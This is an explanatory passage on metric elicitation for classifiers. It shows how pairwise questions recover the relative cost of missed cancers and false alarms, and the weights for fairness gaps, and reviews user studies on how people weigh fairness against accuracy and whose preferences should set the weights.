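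Suppose that, for a doctor, a missed cancer is five times as bad as a false alarm, which makes w about 0.83, but the doctor could not have given that ratio. The team knows only that a missed cancer is worse, so w is between 0.5 and 1. The team then asks the doctor to choose between pairs of systems tested on the same 100 patients. In each pair, one system misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms.

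| Question | Fewer missed cancers | Extra false alarms | Break-even w | Does the doctor accept the extra alarms? | Remaining range of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 0.875 | No | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 0.8125 | Yes | 0.8125 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 5 | 27 | 0.844 | No | 0.8125 to 0.844 |

In the first question, 12 extra false alarms prevent 4 misses, so the systems are equally good if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The doctor accepts the extra false alarms, which shows that a miss costs more than three false alarms. After three answers, the cost ratio could still be as high as 7, so the order of B and C, which break even at 6.7, is undecided. After the fourth, the ratio must lie between about 4.3 and 5.4. This ranks the three classifiers C, B, A, because A and B break even at 2.

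If A, B and C were the only candidates, the team could skip the search and ask the doctor to choose between B and C, then, if necessary, between A and B. The search is more useful when there are dozens of candidates or the team plans to train new ones.

A single wrong answer can make the final estimate wrong. If the doctor had mistakenly refused the first trade, all later questions would have concerned values of w below 0.75. The search would then have ended between 0.72 and 0.75, even if the doctor had answered every later question correctly. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their method tolerates errors, but they assume that people make them only when they find the two options almost equally good.

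### Ten people and their weights

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tried a search of this kind on ten people. Hiranandani describes the study in more detail. The researchers trained a model on half of a data set of 699 breast tumours and applied many thresholds to the other half to get a range of classifiers. Each w has one best threshold, so finding a person's favourite threshold also finds their w. In each round, a website asked the person to compare classifiers at evenly spaced thresholds, then kept the half of the range that had to contain their favourite. It stopped when the range was at most 0.05 wide, which takes five rounds of at most three questions each.

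Each question showed two systems' results for 100 patients side by side, as flow charts and bar charts. After the search, the website asked 15 more questions to check how often the recovered weights predicted the person's choices, without saying that the questions' purpose had changed. The predictions matched at least 87% of the choices for nine of the ten people, and 73% for the other.

Ali and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how good these figures are without a baseline. The check questions were probably easy, because the researchers drew each pair of systems at random from a circle of possible results. For pairs drawn this way, the disagreement rate between two sets of weights is proportional to the angle between them. Plain accuracy would therefore agree with someone whose w is 0.875 on about 80% of pairs, and always picking the system that misses fewer cancers would agree on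 about 95%. With only 15 questions, a match of 87% doesn't show that the search found much more than which error the person considered worse.

The interviews after the task give better support to the method. All ten people said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier. When the numbers were close, they found the choice hard and seemed to take longer, which fits the assumption that people choose wrongly mainly between close pairs.

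The recovered weights differed widely:

| w | Cost ratio | People | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.8 | 1 | C |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 1 | C |
| 0.86 | 6.1 | 3 | C |
| 0.875 | 7 | 3 | B |
| 0.97 | 31 | 2 | B |

Half of the group would get C and half would get B. The search located w only to within about 0.016, so the six people in the third and fourth rows are too close to the break-even ratio of 6.7 to be sure about. The other four clearly disagree.

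Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement. The average w is 0.845, a cost ratio of about 5.5, which ranks C first, but the average of the ten cost ratios is about 10.5, which ranks B first. Both averages fall in gaps between the participants' ratios, so using either one would impose a preference that nobody expressed.

The ten participants were also an unusual group to ask about cancer. They were aged 25 to 28, all had at least some graduate education, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. Some said a description of the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm would have helped them choose.

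### Finding the fairness weights

The combined score also needs weights for the gaps between groups, and a trade-off weight λ. A person's choice between two ordinary classifiers reflects all of these weights at once. Hiranandani and colleagues separate the weights in three stages by asking people about specially constructed systems.

The search begins with systems that have the same error rates in every group. There are then no gaps between groups, so the person's choices depend only on the error weights. Suppose one system has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and the other has rates of 15% and 20%. Someone who finds them equally good gives a percentage point of false negative rate twice the weight of a percentage point of false positive rate.

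Gap weights are harder to obtain because a change in one group's error rate can widen or narrow a gap, depending on which group is worse off. To remove this ambiguity, the method fixes group 2's error rates at those of a rule that flags everyone, with a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. Group 1's rates can't go below zero or above 100%, so each extra miss in group 1 widens the false negative gap and each extra false alarm narrows the false positive gap. The method then repeats the questions with a rule that flags nobody in group 2, which reverses both effects. Since the error weights are already known, the two sets of answers determine the gap weights.

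Another binary search finds λ, the last weight. It holds all groups but one at the error rates of a coin toss and varies the rates of the remaining group. Ordinary classifiers can illustrate the principle. If the other weights are equal, classifiers D and E tie at a λ of 1/6, so a person who prefers E has a λ above 1/6.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights. With k classes, there are k × (k − 1) kinds of error to weight, both overall and for each pair of groups. The next table applies the formula from Hiranandani and colleagues for their version, using the cancer study's tolerance of 0.05 and rounding up to whole rounds.

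| Classes | Groups | Weights | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 260 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 580 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 1,220 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 2,820 |
| 5 | 5 | 221 | 31,940 |

The formula repeats each search four times, which is unnecessary with two classes, so about 80 questions might be enough in the simplest case. At ten seconds a question, 2,820 questions would still take almost eight hours. A score that leaves out gaps needs fewer questions. Bhateja and colleagues needed 120 for one with two classes and two other attributes, such as price and speed, at a much finer tolerance.

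Hiranandani and colleagues tested the three stages only with simulated people, for whom the elicited scores ranked classifiers almost perfectly. A real doctor might refuse to compare two systems that both flag every member of one group, or might react to how unfair both are instead of weighing their differences.

### How people weigh fairness

Surveys of fairness preferences suggest that the form of the score may be as hard to get right as its weights. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) held sessions of nearly two hours in which people without AI training assessed a model that rates credit applicants. Each person chose which features to check for unfairness, such as gender or age, then a fairness measure for each feature and the most unfairness they would accept. The analysis covered 26 people and their 128 pairings of a feature with a measure.

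Only 30 of the 128 pairs used equal opportunity or equalized odds, which the combined score can express. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular choice, with 31. It requires that changing only the feature in question, such as a person's age, would not change the decision. Asking people about group error rates could not reveal that preference. Nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty people used different measures for different features. Ten changed their priorities by the end of the session, so asking them earlier might have produced different weights.

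The participants who chose equalized odds for foreign workers accepted 3.2% unfairness on average, a stricter limit than the 10% that developers commonly allow. Classifiers D and F, with gaps of 20 points, would both fail under such a limit.

People in a much larger survey were more willing to accept unfairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 Americans one of four scenarios each and asked about several trade-offs. For the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the options ranged from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect. The table shows the share who chose one of the two options that put accuracy first.

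| Scenario | Accuracy first |
|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 80% |
| Health insurance | 78% |
| Mortgages | 75% |
| Hiring | 68% |

Much of the contrast probably comes from the different questions participants were asked. In Bosri and colleagues' study, more fairness meant more wrong results, while Luo and colleagues asked how much unfairness was acceptable without mentioning any loss from reducing it. The wording may also have mattered. Bosri and colleagues deliberately described bias as "favoring" a group, and some participants thought this less harmful than marginalizing one, although the people left out lose either way. Many participants also considered wrong results unfair in themselves, so choosing accuracy wasn't always choosing against fairness.

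Bosri and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. However, their four scenarios, with roughly 100 respondents each, did not differ significantly in how people weighed fairness against accuracy. They differed significantly only when people weighed fairness against two risks to privacy. The answers can't be converted into a λ because the options used phrases such as "slightly incorrect" instead of numbers.

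Averages can also hide small groups with strong views. In the job-matching survey by Yokota and Nakao, the 92 people outside the two largest clusters did have preferences on fairness, but they disagreed. One cluster of 41 wanted qualified Black and White applicants to have equal chances and gave little weight to equal selection rates. Another cluster of 22 wanted the reverse. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could marginalize such groups. Giving each racial group its own average wouldn't be enough either, because race was a poor guide to what people wanted. About 84% of the participants who weren't White belonged to the two largest clusters.

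### Whose answers should count?

Stating a weight makes a value judgement open to challenge. If a hospital announces that it counts a missed cancer as five false alarms, patients can object that five is too few. A hospital that picks the most accurate system has also made a value judgement, because accuracy counts both errors equally, but patients may never notice it. This is a strong argument for stating weights, even rough ones, but it doesn't determine whom to ask for them.

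Hiranandani and colleagues allow the answers to come from one expert, a group of experts or all the users of a service. For an online service, they suggest running two classifiers on different users and treating the users' engagement as the preference. Engagement would be a poor guide in lending or hiring, because people the system wrongly rejects never become users, so their preferences would not be counted.

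Who sets the weights matters most when the two errors hurt different people. A patient screened for cancer could suffer either a missed cancer or a false alarm, and so has reason to weigh both. In lending, a default hurts the bank, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. Either, asked alone, may well play down the other's loss. Luo and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they themselves would have received good credit, because earlier research had found that people judge a system fairer when it favours them.

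The people affected may also lack information that experts have. Nine of the 26 people in the study by Luo and colleagues said understanding the fairness measures took considerable time and effort. Bosri and colleagues found that some participants believed automated systems handle large amounts of data without error. Both findings are reasons to explain the choices better, but experts can know how a system works without knowing how much a wrongful refusal matters to the person refused.

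When people disagree about the weights, a team can sometimes avoid choosing between them by checking which rankings hold under everyone's weights. The ten participants in the cancer study had cost ratios from 1.8 to 31, and C costs less than A at every ratio above 0.83. The team can therefore discard A without settling whose weights are right. It still has to choose between B and C, a choice most likely to harm the patients whose cancers C would miss and the healthy people B would wrongly flag.
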